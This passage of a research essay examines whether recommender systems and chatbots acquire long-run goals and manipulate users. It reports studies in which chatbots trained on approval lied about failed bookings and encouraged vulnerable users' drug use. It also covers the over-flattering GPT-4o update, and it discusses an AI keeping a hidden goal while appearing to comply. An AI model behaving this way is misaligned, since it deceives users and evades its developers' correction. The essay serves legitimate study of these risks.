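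Simple statistics support him. Suppose the true effects of a test's variants on retention follow a bell curve. On average, the best of 10 variants will be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Testing 1,000 variants instead of 10 only about doubles the gain.

Measurement error further reduces the gain from selection. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.05% and the test measures each with an error of 0.1%, choosing the apparent best of 10 candidates improves retention by about 0.03% on average, compared with 0.08% if the test were perfect. Real tests can have large errors relative to the effect. In Kuaishou's live comparison of AURO with RLUR, the uncertainty was more than half the gain in retention.

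Companies also have to choose between measuring long-run effects and selecting often. In Krueger and colleagues' game, the benefit of cooperating arrives one step later, so the outer loop can respond to it and still select very frequently. A feed's effect on whether people return next month takes a month to appear. Week-long tests would allow 52 successive rounds of selection in a year but miss next month's returns, while year-long tests would allow only one round. In that year, a ranker that updates daily, like LinkedIn's, would go through 365 rounds of training for immediate reactions.

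Testing many changes at once helps with this. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, a set of slides by Collis on the Facebook study, reports that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests a day. Forecasts such as Google's also help, because they let a company run a short test instead of a long one. Neither gives the company feedback nearly as detailed as that used in gradient descent, which indicates how to adjust each parameter. An A/B test shows only which complete variant did better on a few metrics.

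But the relative strength of the two processes matters only when they act on the same part of the system. Population-based training copies an agent's parameters, so in the game it competed with training that pushed those parameters towards defection. Companies mostly select design choices, such as which reactions to predict, how much weight to give each one, and which rules to apply afterwards. Gradient descent often does not change these. When X reduced the weight of a reply, no training process was pushing it back up. The effects of even weak selection can accumulate in settings like these.

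The number of tests a company needs therefore depends on what it is trying to change. A modest number of variants could be enough to tune a few ranking weights for retention, provided that each variant keeps the same users until the delayed effect appears and has enough of them to distinguish that effect from noise. Selecting for a long-run goal inside the network would be much harder, because networks with such a goal would have to appear among the variants, gain a measurable advantage from the goal, and keep it through the daily training that followed. An automated system that copied trained parameters between thousands of live variants would come closer to the conditions in which Krueger and colleagues saw cooperation emerge. In the tests that Google and Meta describe, people choose between designs, so the tests are a plausible source of long-run objectives for the company's whole system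 but a weak source for the model itself.

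## How feeds and chatbots can change users without planning to

When Google showed people more advertisements, they gradually became less willing to click on them, which Google would have preferred to avoid. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has made the stronger claim that feeds change people because doing so increases engagement.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) argues that a feed algorithm that maximises clicks does better by changing what people like than by showing them what they already like, because the change makes their clicks easier to predict. People with extreme political views tend to be more predictable than centrists, so the algorithm gains by making its users more extreme. Russell compares the algorithm to "any rational entity" that learns to change its environment, which in this case is the user's mind.

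### By-product, incentive or aim

Russell's claim covers both what happens to users and why. There are three possible explanations for what happens, and each requires different evidence.

A change in a user's tastes may be a by-product. Suppose a feed shows someone cat videos because that person clicks on them, and the person grows fonder of cats. The feed would have shown the same videos even if the person's tastes could never change.

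The change may come from an incentive, meaning that training favours certain choices because of how they change the user. A system trained this way would choose differently if users' tastes could not change.

Or the change may be an aim, meaning that the trained network has an internal goal of changing the user's tastes.

Russell gives the researchers the benefit of the doubt and sees the effect as a by-product of how they designed the algorithms, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of one of his talks. Calling it a by-product means only that nobody intended it, so training could still have favoured it.

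For Russell's argument to work as stated, training has to reward the system for clicks that come later, after today's post has changed the user. LinkedIn's ranker isn't rewarded this way, because it learns only to predict reactions to each post. Even a system that was might not learn to change users, because the incentive might be too weak. Matching posts to people's present tastes raises clicks immediately, while tastes change slowly and for many reasons unrelated to the feed. A feed can also get more clicks by introducing someone to a channel they turn out to enjoy, which gives them new information without necessarily changing what they want.

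Changing people as a by-product is much easier. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's tastes and each item as arrows of equal length. The user's liking for an item is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, so it is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. Seeing an item changes the user's tastes:

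new tastes ∝ old tastes + η × (liking for the item) × (item)

where η measures how impressionable the user is. The user's arrow turns towards items they like and away from items they dislike.

Suppose someone's liking for an item starts at 0.5 and η is 0.1. If the feed keeps showing them that item, their liking rises to 0.83 after 10 showings and 0.97 after 20. Repeating any item that the user mildly likes has this effect, so the feed doesn't need to look ahead or even learn anything. Keeping a user's tastes roughly stable takes deliberate effort in this model, though Dean and Morgenstern also show that a designer can do it by choosing a mixture of items, provided the catalogue is varied enough.

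The result depends on the assumed rule. Dean and Morgenstern mention evidence that people quickly tire of very similar recommendations, which would have the opposite effect. But the model shows that a feed can change its users without having any incentive to do so. All the recommenders in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed also changed their users, including those without an outer loop.

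### A recommender that learned to polarise

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses a simulation in which a recommender can get more clicks by polarising users, and tests whether a standard learning algorithm would discover this. The recommender shows a user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It gets a reward of 1 for each click. The discount factor γ is 0.999, so a click on the last post counts for about 97% as much as a click on the first.

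The simulation has five users: one "strong left", one "strong right", two moderates and a centrist. The "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. The "strong right" user has the same chances with left and right swapped. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on later left-wing posts tends to rise, up to a limit of 75%. The same happens in reverse to right-wing users. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research suggesting that exposure to the other side can polarise people, though they say it greatly simplifies the real process.

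To see why the trick works, suppose each right-wing post multiplies the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.1. Showing only left-wing posts yields 12 expected clicks. Showing seven right-wing posts first yields only 0.7 expected clicks from those seven, but raises the user's chance of clicking on left-wing posts to the 75% limit. The remaining 23 posts, all left-wing, then yield about 17 more, for a total of about 18. With γ at 0, the recommender would never show the right-wing posts, because each one immediately yields 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing post. In this example, the recommender gains from polarising the user only if γ is above about 0.88.

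The recommender used Q-learning, the method from Krueger and colleagues' game, but also took later rewards into account. With left-wing and right-wing users, it learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the posts, it tested which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed posts from the opposing side, although few of them got clicks. In the second half, it showed posts from the user's own side. It followed the same strategy with simulated users who were not in its training.

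The recommender showed centrist posts to the centrist user. The simulation has no rule for polarising centrists, so giving up clicks at first would not have produced more later. The recommender therefore passes both parts of the test for an objective beyond the next post. It gives up immediate clicks when doing so leads to more clicks later, and not otherwise.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the recommender can affect users' preferences and would earn more reward by doing so. A recommender "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences. The second definition is a good test for an incentive, but it can also include by-products. Suppose a short-sighted ranker shows someone cat videos, they grow fonder of cats, and the next day's training makes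 the ranker show them more. The ranker meets the definition because it would have learned something different if tastes were fixed, yet it never gave anything up to change the user. Checking for such a sacrifice helps to separate by-products from behaviour driven by an incentive.

The recommender had an incentive to polarise people, but there is little reason to say that it aimed to. Its only inputs are how many posts from each source it has shown and how many the user has clicked on, and it learns to estimate future clicks. Any estimate of the user's opinions is implicit in those counts.

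The tampering also earned little more than a crude alternative, which showed random posts for the first third of the sequence and then stuck with whichever source had the highest click rate. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because the learner kept arriving at the harmful strategy even though a safer one earned about as much. But the alternative also causes some polarisation, and gets some of the same benefit by accident, because about three of its ten random posts would come from the side opposed to a partisan user.

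Thirty posts could easily fit into one visit, so if people's opinions changed as fast as they do in this simulation, a system trained only within sessions could learn to polarise them. Real opinions presumably change more slowly, so the recommender would need a longer horizon to learn this.

### Predicting and penalising shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compare short-sighted and long-horizon recommenders. They also test whether a company could predict, before releasing a new recommender, how it will change people, and could train it to avoid unwanted changes.

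In their simulation, a user's tastes are a point on a circle, and most users start near 130°. At each of ten steps, the recommender offers a selection of items and the user picks one. Users are more likely to pick items they like, but how consistently they do so depends on where they are on the circle. Where choices are least random, a user choosing between two equally common items, with likings of 1 and 0, would pick the preferred item 98% of the time. Near 80°, the figure would be 73%. More consistent users bring more engagement, so Russell's premise that some users are more predictable is part of the design.

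Users' tastes change according to a rule adapted from economics. People drift towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, while trying not to lose too much enjoyment by their present standards. If a feed offers mostly one kind of item, it becomes convenient to like that kind.

Carroll and colleagues score each recommender in three ways. The first score measures how much users like the items they choose at the moment of choice. The second measures how much they would like the same items given the tastes they began with. The third uses the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations, a change the paper calls a "natural" shift. The penalised recommenders train on the sum of all three scores, so they lose reward if they change users in ways that the users' original or "natural" selves would not appreciate.

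| Recommender | Judged by current tastes | By original tastes | By "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender gets 31% more engagement than the myopic one. It does so by pushing users into a narrow region of the circle far from where they started. By the end, they are choosing items that they would, on average, have felt neutral about at the start.

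The myopic recommender also pushed users away from their natural path, in the same direction but less strongly. Its score fell from 5.71 to 1.99 when items were judged by users' original tastes. Its training counted only the current step, so it had no incentive to change users. Making the recommender myopic therefore reduced unwanted shifts in this simulation but did not prevent them.

To predict shifts in users' tastes, Carroll and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 sequences of simulated users' choices, without showing it the tastes themselves. It learned to infer those tastes from the choices and to forecast how they would change under a different recommender. The researchers then trained new long-horizon recommenders entirely on this model and tested them on the original simulated users. The penalised version scored 15.52 across the three measures and the unpenalised version scored 3.36.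 The model had overestimated the unpenalised version's score at 7.17, but it ranked the two correctly, which would matter most to a company choosing between them.

However, the penalty reduced engagement, measured by current tastes, from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this drop slight, but a company that sells advertising would probably disagree.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to using random recommendations as the standard for acceptable change because people often want their tastes to change. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes otherwise, and would benefit from a recommender that helped. The penalty would discourage such help. Ashton and Franklin propose asking people which changes they would welcome, though they acknowledge that a recommender might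 then influence those wishes as well. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes and intend it as a cautious first step.

Neither simulation shows how much real feeds change people, because the researchers wrote the rules by which users change. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule that makes opposing posts polarise users, and Carroll and colleagues wrote the rule that makes users adapt to what the feed offers. Carroll and colleagues also chose a setting in which a long-horizon learner would act on its incentive to change users, and they say that real settings may not share this property. The simulations do show that learners can find and use an opportunity to change users when one exists.

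### What experiments on real feeds have found

Recent randomised experiments show that the way a real feed ranks posts can change users' political attitudes, although the effects are usually small and depend on what researchers change.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. After three days with an unchanged feed, some participants saw fewer of these posts for a week, others saw more, and control groups saw their usual feed.

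The researchers asked people how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Each change is about as large as three years of the recent rise in hostility between American parties. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so it is not clear how long the effect lasts.

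Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the ranking that X used in 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one, and surveyed them about seven weeks later. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For instance, those who were switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The algorithm had no significant effect on which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

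Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw in the chronological feed. This may also help explain why earlier experiments at Meta, which replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, found no effect on political attitudes. It also shows how a feed's influence can last much longer than its objective.

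The largest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people over six months. The rankings promoted material such as constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or reliable news. Together they reduced an index of hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations, including a drop of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one. They had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The rankings were delivered through a browser extension that worked only on desktop computers, so changing a whole platform could have a larger effect.

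The experiment also provides some evidence about Russell's claim. If polarised people are more profitable users, a ranking that makes people less polarised should reduce engagement. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32, but Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement. The test is indirect, because changing the posts in a feed also changes how interesting it is in the moment. Still, the results give little support to the idea that polarising people reliably keeps them engaged.

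None of these effects shows that the system has an aim. Piccardi and colleagues' extension moved posts up or down by a fixed rule, without any reward or learning, and still changed how people felt about their political opponents. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalising a popularity ranking and rewarding engagement together made an audience more polarised, even though ranking by popularity doesn't require predicting how people will change.

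To find an incentive, researchers would have to vary the recommender's training instead of the posts. They could train one recommender with γ set to 0 and an otherwise identical one with a long horizon, then apply the two-part test to both. An outsider with a browser extension can't do this, and none of these experiments attempted it.

### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot has more ways to influence people than a feed ranker, because it writes its own messages instead of choosing from existing posts. Companies can also train it on user feedback. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a chatbot learns from approval that users sometimes give for the wrong reasons.

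They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations, labelled those with especially good ratings as examples to imitate and those with especially bad ratings as examples to avoid, and trained the chatbot on both. They then repeated the process with the updated chatbot. The conversations came from four tasks:

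- In *therapy-talk*, a user wants to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and approves of encouragement.
- In *booking-assistance*, the chatbot tries to book a ticket but gets an error message that the user can't see.
- In *action-advice*, a user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and later gives better ratings if they try it and enjoy it.
- In *political-questions*, a user reveals an opinion and approves of agreement.

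The feedback covered only one reply in *therapy-talk* and *political-questions*, and two in the other tasks. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds of training. The chatbot encouraged violence and drug use, told people that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful actions, and agreed with extreme political views. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

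The researchers ran *therapy-talk* again with a more realistic mix of users, only some of whom approved of bad advice. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to identify them from information about their character and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The low percentage offers little protection because the chatbot can respond differently to different people. Suppose 2 users in 100 are vulnerable and reward only encouragement, while the other 98 reward only good advice. Giving everyone good advice earns 98 approvals, but giving each group what it rewards earns 100. The average gain is small, but in conversations with the vulnerable users, training rewards only encouragement. A standard test on typical users would miss this. Scores on existing tests for flattery and toxic language barely changed, and with 2% vulnerable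 users they did not change at all.

The researchers tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Having a second language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in *booking-assistance* it also changed the form of the deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began to talk people out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

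That looks like planning. To test whether it was, the researchers asked a version of the chatbot trained on *therapy-talk* to write out private reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, quite often showed a willingness to manipulate the user for the user's own good, and in rare cases expressed openly harmful motives. This would be evidence of an aim if the reasoning accurately recorded how the model reached its reply, but Williams and colleagues point out that models' written reasoning can differ from what drives their answers. The training had not used written reasoning, so it may have changed the chatbot's replies first, and the chatbot may then have produced justifications to fit them.

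The experiment therefore gives strong evidence of an incentive but only weak evidence of an aim. Its main limitation is that it involved no real people. Real users would also differ in how often they approve of harmful advice, although the 2% result suggests that the problem can arise even if most of them don't approve of it.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o update

A milder version of the problem reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users found that it flattered them and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

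In a post that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. User ratings were thus only part of the cause, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated their effect.

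OpenAI launched the model after it did well in offline evaluations and people in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results, and its launch checks included no specific test for flattery. *The New York Times* reported in November 2025, citing OpenAI employees, that people who tried the new version were also more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. If so, OpenAI chose the version partly for a longer-run result, although the reward from ratings applied to single replies. Selection of this kind can favour flattery even if the model has no objective beyond the current reply.

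Later research suggests why flattery does well in such tests. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, a flattering model made people more certain they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants still rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. Optimising for either ratings or return visits would therefore have favoured the flattering model, even though it did people more harm.

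### What a longer horizon adds

Short horizons were part of the cause in several of these cases. A chatbot gains by lying about a failed booking only because the user rates the conversation before finding out. Suppose the lie earns 1 point now, an honest admission earns 0, and the user's anger on discovering the lie at the airport loses 5. Training that counts only the points earned during the conversation rewards the lie. Training that also counted the later loss at a quarter of its weight would favour honesty, since the lie would then be worth 1 − 1.25 = −0.25. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI similarly said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

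A system can harm people without foresight or a long-run objective, and giving it more foresight would sometimes reduce the harm. But a longer horizon also adds a direct incentive to influence people. A chatbot rewarded for visits over the next month gets more reward if the user comes to depend on it. Kuaishou's reward for shorter return times can also favour changes in what people want that bring them back sooner.

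In Carroll and colleagues' results, the effect of a longer horizon depended on what the reward measured. Judged by users' original tastes, a longer horizon made the recommender worse when engagement was the only reward, but better when the penalty was included. The long-horizon learner was more effective at shaping its users' future in both cases, and the penalty gave it an incentive to preserve their original tastes.

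There is little evidence yet that longer horizons make chatbots more manipulative in practice. Williams and colleagues trained over up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve, which is plausible but goes beyond what the experiment shows.

Influence that builds up over a long time would also be harder to detect. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) warns that subtle behaviour of this kind may go unnoticed without dedicated monitoring, and that people may disagree about whether a given change in users was harmful. A false booking confirmation is easy to recognise once the user reaches the airport, but someone whose tastes shift gradually over a year of daily visits may be unable to tell how much the system contributed.

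## The stamp collector rewarded once a day, and how long-run goals might arise

A feed can change its users without aiming to. A network might also acquire a goal that its reward doesn't require. AI safety researchers discuss this possibility with a thought experiment about an AI that collects stamps. Every evening its developers reward it for the stamps it collected that day, and training credits the reward only to that day's choices. Nothing it does today affects its reward for tomorrow, and unlike in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, no outer loop compares stamp collectors over longer periods. Could the AI still come to want stamps in general?

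On most days, an AI that wants as many stamps as possible today behaves the same as one that wants as many as possible ever. They behave differently only when getting more stamps today means getting fewer later. Suppose that, an hour before the evening count, the AI can either buy 5 stamps nearby or order 20 that will arrive tomorrow. An AI whose goal is limited to the day buys the 5, while one whose goal has no time limit orders the 20 and gives up 5 stamps' worth of reward.

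Kuaishou's RLUR might make a similar sacrifice, but its reward counts return visits. The stamp collector would make the sacrifice for an outcome that its training reward did not count.

### Gold coins in ten minutes or over all time

Carlsmith discusses an AI whose training rewards it for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. It might learn to pursue coins within those ten minutes or coins over all time, and both goals could earn the same reward. Training could therefore produce the second goal even though no adjustment to the network depended on what happened after the ten minutes.

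One reason to expect long-run goals is that many goals have no natural time limit. If developers give an AI five minutes to solve each maths problem, it may learn to work quickly but still care whether someone solves the problem after the time is up. Making it indifferent to everything after the deadline would take extra work, and developers may not know how to do it.

Carlsmith uses human evolution as an example of how such a goal can arise. Natural selection has been running for only a few billion years, so it can't have favoured anyone for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now. Yet some people try to influence the very distant future. This shows that a process can produce goals that reach far beyond anything it selected for, but not that this is likely. Most people don't plan on that scale, and Carlsmith worries that AI researchers who do may overestimate how natural it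 is. Selection also gave people some concern for the future to build on, since a parent's care affects children for decades, whereas the stamp collector's training gives it no such concern.

The main argument against expecting unlimited goals is that training doesn't push towards them and sometimes pushes against them. By definition, events after the incentivised episode can't directly teach the network to care about them. If caring about them reduces reward within the episode, training makes the resulting behaviour less likely. Carlsmith imagines the maths AI spending its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem within a century, because it calculates that this gives the best chance of an eventual solution. The letter earns no reward, so training discourages such letters.

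How much protection this gives depends on how often the two goals conflict. Suppose the stamp collector averages 50 stamps a day and can order stamps for the next day on one day in a hundred. If it always ordered, it would lose only 5 stamps in every 5,000, or 0.1% of its total reward. But it would lose about a tenth of its reward on each day it ordered, and training can correct that specific choice only if it comes up during training.

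Developers can create such conflicts deliberately. Carlsmith suggests letting an AI give up coins within the episode to get more later, and training against the choice to wait. This would be less reliable with an AI that understood its own training, because it might make the choice its developers wanted while keeping its goal.

### Whether longer episodes change the argument

According to Carlsmith, the basic argument against unlimited goals applies equally to AIs trained on five-minute and month-long episodes, even though the longer episodes might seem much more likely to produce such goals. Training on a month of consequences puts no direct pressure on an AI to care about the state of distant galaxies in the year five trillion. It also penalises the AI for giving up reward within the month for something that comes later.

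Carlsmith still has a "very hazy" intuition that longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. An AI trained on them would have more practice at predicting distant consequences, which might make an unlimited goal easier to acquire. The stamp collector example suggests another reason, which is that training would have fewer chances to correct an unlimited goal. If the developers counted stamps once a month, ordering 20 for tomorrow would usually be the right choice under either goal, and only orders that arrived after the end of the month would distinguish the two.

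RLUR's twenty-session horizon therefore explains why it might give up watch time today for visits next week, but gives little reason to expect it to do the same for visits next year.

### Whether training favours goals without a time limit

"Collect stamps" is a simpler goal than "collect stamps until 11:59 tonight". If training tends to find the simplest of several solutions that earn the same reward, it might leave out the time limit. This would happen only if the limit took up a meaningful part of the network and leaving it out saved enough to outweigh any reward that the unlimited goal lost.

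Carlsmith thinks training probably does favour simplicity to some extent, because a network that uses fewer parameters (its adjustable numbers) for one purpose has more left for earning reward. But he suspects that a simpler goal saves very few parameters. A capable network must already represent many concepts to do its work, so it needs extra parameters only to pick out one of them as the goal. Even if it had 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion, 50 binary digits could label each one uniquely. At one parameter per digit, the label would use one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network.

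The estimate is rough and concerns the choice between different goals, but a time limit should add similarly little complexity, because the stamp collector already needs to know when the count takes place in order to plan its day. Simplicity could still decide between the two goals if they never conflicted in training, since even a tiny advantage can break a tie, but the argument from simplicity is weak if they did conflict.

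A network could also learn a time limit in the wrong units. Carlsmith points out that an AI may measure time in steps or words processed instead of hours. Suppose the stamp collector takes 500 actions a day during training and learns to care about the stamps it will get within 500 actions. If its developers later slow it to 100 actions a day, it will care about stamps up to five days ahead. A music recommender that learned to choose songs for their effect on the next ten tracks could likewise look beyond the session if its listeners began to play only three tracks a visit. This explanation is more plausible than the one from simplicity because it requires only that hours and actions were correlated during training, but it would extend the goal by days, not indefinitely.

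### Imitating people with long-run aims

An AI could also pick up long-run aims by learning to imitate people who have them. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, first learn to predict the next word or part of a word in huge amounts of human writing. The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that this training rewards thinking about the future. To predict a strong chess player's next move, for example, it helps to work out how the opponent will reply.

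The training also rewards preparation. A model's calculations at one word can help it predict later words as well as the next one, so training improves them for both purposes. When a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it starts to retrieve facts such as the tower's location, even though the next word is probably "is". In informal experiments, the essay's author and colleagues tried to remove this incentive from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Performance suffered more in larger models, but the essay gives no figures.

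But this stage gives a model no incentive to influence the future. The text already exists, so the model can't make later words easier to predict by choosing a particular word now. The essay calls this consequence-blindness. Such a model can still reproduce a politician's pursuit of power or a collector's ten-year plan, but those aims belong to the characters it is imitating.

A stamp collector built on a language model might therefore act like a devoted human collector, who cares about next year's stamps as well as today's. Developers often build agents on language models, and a prompt can easily set up such a character. The character's aims are less certain to survive the daily reward, because ordering stamps for tomorrow still reduces the AI's reward today. Even so, the case for imitation is stronger than the case for simplicity, because the training data already contains long-run aims.

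Companies also deliberately give chatbots some concern for the future. Carlsmith notes that a company wants its harmless chatbot to refuse to help with building a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years, although the training may use only short conversations. In a later essay, Carlsmith concludes from other researchers' experiments that ordinary chatbot training can produce concern for what happens after the current conversation, so developers shouldn't expect short-sighted goals by default.

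### Rewards that contain a forecast

Tonight's reward can also include a forecast, as SHPI's does. If an expert awarded the stamp collector half a point for each stamp it seemed likely to receive tomorrow, ordering 20 stamps for tomorrow would earn 10 points, while buying 5 today would earn 5. The AI might come to want tomorrow's stamps, or it might want only the expert's approval.

Rewarding an AI for the forecast long-run results of its actions is the most reliable way to produce far-sighted behaviour, since training rewards that behaviour directly. Long-run goals that arise this way are less surprising, because the developers chose to include long-run results in the reward. A long-run goal that differed from the intended one would be a surprise. Carlsmith suggests that forecasts make such a goal more likely because they are noisier than actual outcomes. For example, a company might reward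 plans that look profitable over three years without being able to see which of them would also do serious harm. Its training would then fail to distinguish an AI that cares about the harm from one that doesn't.

An AI can also plan far ahead without caring about the distant outcome. Carlsmith imagines a user who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically within a year. The AI cares only about getting the user's approval for the next step it proposes. If the user can recognise good steps, the AI does best by proposing steps that lead to the billion dollars. It may have to think a year ahead to find them, but its own goal is satisfied as soon as the user approves.

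*MONA* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper whose name stands for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", uses this combination as a safety method. David Lindner, who worked on it, explained on the podcast AXRP (2025) that each action earns two rewards. One is for immediate results, and is often zero for the intermediate steps of a plan. The other reflects how much sense the action seems to make in the long term. Training maximises their sum at each step and gives an action no credit for later rewards. An agent therefore gains nothing from a step that looks pointless to its overseers but would help it to exploit a flaw in the reward later. In experiments, the method prevented multi-step exploits that ordinary reinforcement learning produced, even when the overseers couldn't detect them.

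### What a feed ranker could do with such a goal

A stamp collector that cared only about today's stamps could also prepare for tomorrow as part of a bargain. A dealer might offer it stamps today if it made sure the payment would arrive tomorrow, which would give it a reason to put money in the account. This requires the AI to understand the offer and make a credible promise, which an ordinary feed ranker can't do.

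A ranker also rarely needs to represent the future or its own training. LinkedIn's Feed SR, for example, only predicts reactions and never has to compare plans. Carlsmith notes that AlphaStar, an AI that plays StarCraft, adapts flexibly enough to win but would need to be much more goal-directed than the game requires before it could be playing well as part of a longer plan. Predicting likes requires even less goal-directedness than winning at StarCraft.

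If Feed SR somehow had the goal of bringing members back, it could pursue that goal only by distorting its predictions. Suppose a post would bring a member back next week, and the member has a 20% chance of liking it. The ranker might predict 30% to move the post up the feed. On posts like this, its average log loss, a standard measure of prediction error, would rise from 0.500 to 0.526, or about 5%. The next day's labels would push the prediction back towards 20%. Every distorted prediction makes the ranker less accurate, whereas the stamp collector only occasionally has to choose between today and tomorrow.

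A recommender that chooses items directly, like AI VK's, can play a slightly worse track today for a benefit tomorrow without making a false prediction. But its training still favours the track with the higher return within the session, so a long-run goal would survive only if such conflicts were rare or the difference in return was too small for training to detect.

### Rankers built on language models

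Netflix's GenRec starts from a language model, so it could in principle inherit long-run aims from human text. Its base model learned from text about people who form habits, make plans and regret how they spent an evening, and GenRec might use this knowledge to represent what a member will want next month. That would bring it closer to having a goal about next month, but it has little opportunity to develop one. It ranks titles without reasoning in writing, and its task doesn't involve playing a character. If an imitated aim distorted its scores, Netflix's further training on members' choices would also correct them.

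Repeated training also weakens the argument from consequence-blindness, because a recommender learns partly from what people watched as a result of its own recommendations. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* warns that consequence-blindness holds only partly when models learn from data that models have influenced, and that the effect on what they learn is unclear. But this feedback loop, like the one with the cat videos, doesn't require the ranker to have any goal.

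A chatbot that recommended films would have more opportunity than GenRec to pursue a long-run aim, especially if it remembered past conversations and reasoned in writing before it answered. The evidence on how language models reason about time is therefore more relevant to such a chatbot.

### How language models choose between now and later

Much of this evidence comes from offering models imaginary money. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts after a delay of some months, and used the answers to estimate how much delayed money each model valued as highly as $1,000 now. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly:

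value now = amount / (1 + k × delay)

Larger models fitted this curve better. The paper concludes that these models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of the curve alone doesn't establish this, because the weight depends on k and even a hyperbolic curve falls steeply when k is large.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, estimated k for several models and found values below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 now if k is 0.013, and about $89 if k is 0.004. By this measure the models were three to eight times as patient as people, but their patience was unstable. Reasoning step by step made a model with 4 billion parameters less patient and one with 8 billion more patient.

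The researchers also tested whether models would respect a deadline. They offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. In some cases they added a deadline of between one and five years, which only the $20,000 could meet. When there was a deadline, Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, still chose the larger sum about half the time, mainly because of the order in which the options appeared. Several leading commercial models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

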